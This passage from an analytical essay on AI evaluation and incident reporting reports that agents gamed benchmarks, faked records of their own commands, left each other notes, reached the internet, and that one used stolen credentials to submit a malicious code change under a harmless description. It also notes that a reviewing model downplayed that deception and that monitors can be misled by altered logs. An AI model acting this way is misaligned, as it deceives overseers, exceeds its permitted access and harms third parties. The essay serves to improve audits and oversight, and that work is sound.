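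Such a gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove gaming. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks. Most of the difference came from five tasks of a type at which Opus 4.6 is generally strong, and METR suspects the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result. A held-out measure also has to remain inaccessible to AI agents. During the July breach, agents downloaded a private dataset belonging to a related benchmark.

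Another response is the *random audit*, in which people wait until the runs have ended, pick a random sample of them, and examine how the agent got its result in each. The agent can know the audit rule without knowing which runs the auditor will pick.

Wijk and colleagues found clear signs that agents had faked records of their own commands in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%. By the formula used above for red-team tests, a random sample of 40 of those transcripts would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 96. But OpenAI had picked the 1,300 by searching for use of the message board or other signs of the intrusion, so they were not a random sample of its runs. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if those 96 were the only cases among 20,000 runs, an auditor would need to sample about 620 runs for the same 95% chance. Drawing extra runs from tasks that no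 model has ever solved would be more efficient, because agents have the strongest reason to cheat on those.

Faked records can also mislead the auditor. OpenAI states that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both can be true only if the graders and monitors use different records from those transcripts. The alterations Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out better-hidden ones.

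Goodhart's law applies to monitoring too. If a developer trains a model to trigger fewer alerts, the count may fall because the model behaves better or because it hides its misconduct better. METR therefore welcomed OpenAI's practice of not training its models on what their written reasoning reveals, and warned that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misconduct.

### Would an open field have helped?

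METR's standard rule produced 11.3 hours, but its post also explained why nobody should rely on that number. The explanation served the same purpose as an open field for free text, and it prevented a misleading result only because METR chose to write it. METR had no obvious stake in a higher or lower score, whereas a company reporting on its own model might have left the explanation out.

Evaluators could now easily write the missing rule. They could count cheating as failure, also publish the results from the other two ways of treating it, and report "no robust estimate" if either result falls outside the main estimate's 95% interval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, those results were 71 and 270 hours, both above the interval's upper limit of 40 hours, so the rule would have automatically produced the same verdict METR reached. Evaluators should also report the share of runs with cheating every time, as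 drug trials do with a recurring harm.

An open field could have helped OpenAI most in late May. Someone could have written "agents are leaving each other notes and reaching the internet" in it without having foreseen a message board. If that entry had gone to the people responsible for security incidents, they would have known about the activity on 5 July, when OpenAI says they did not. They might then have kept the evaluations closed on 7 July.

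An open field would have helped less on 27 June, when the responders already knew about the message board and still advised against stopping the run. A written entry would have mattered only if someone with more authority had read it or a rule had required a pause. An open field therefore needs a named reader and a default action, such as OpenAI's new 30-minute rule. With tens of thousands of runs, someone must also group similar entries before they reach that reader.

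Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. A compulsory field for anything outside the assigned task would have given them a place to report it. The scoring also needed an outcome for "this task appears impossible". OpenAI now plans to reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

But entries written by an AI system can understate what happened. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. This resembles the coding of suicide attempts as "emotional lability" in a drug trial. In both settings, the overseer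 needs the original record as well as the summary.

The definition matters again once the overseer knows what to count. OpenAI later measured unauthorised communication between agents over the course of one of the training runs behind the research model. The overall rate stayed roughly flat, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. A single row for all unauthorised messages would have hidden that rise, so the template needs a separate row for serious ones.

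In preliminary experiments with OpenAI's new tampering test, models tampered with surrounding systems over 100 times less often when OpenAI added the instructions and software that it uses in its products. The lower rate is relevant to customers, but the breach happened without those protections. OpenAI should therefore report the rate both with and without them, starting with the next model it tests.
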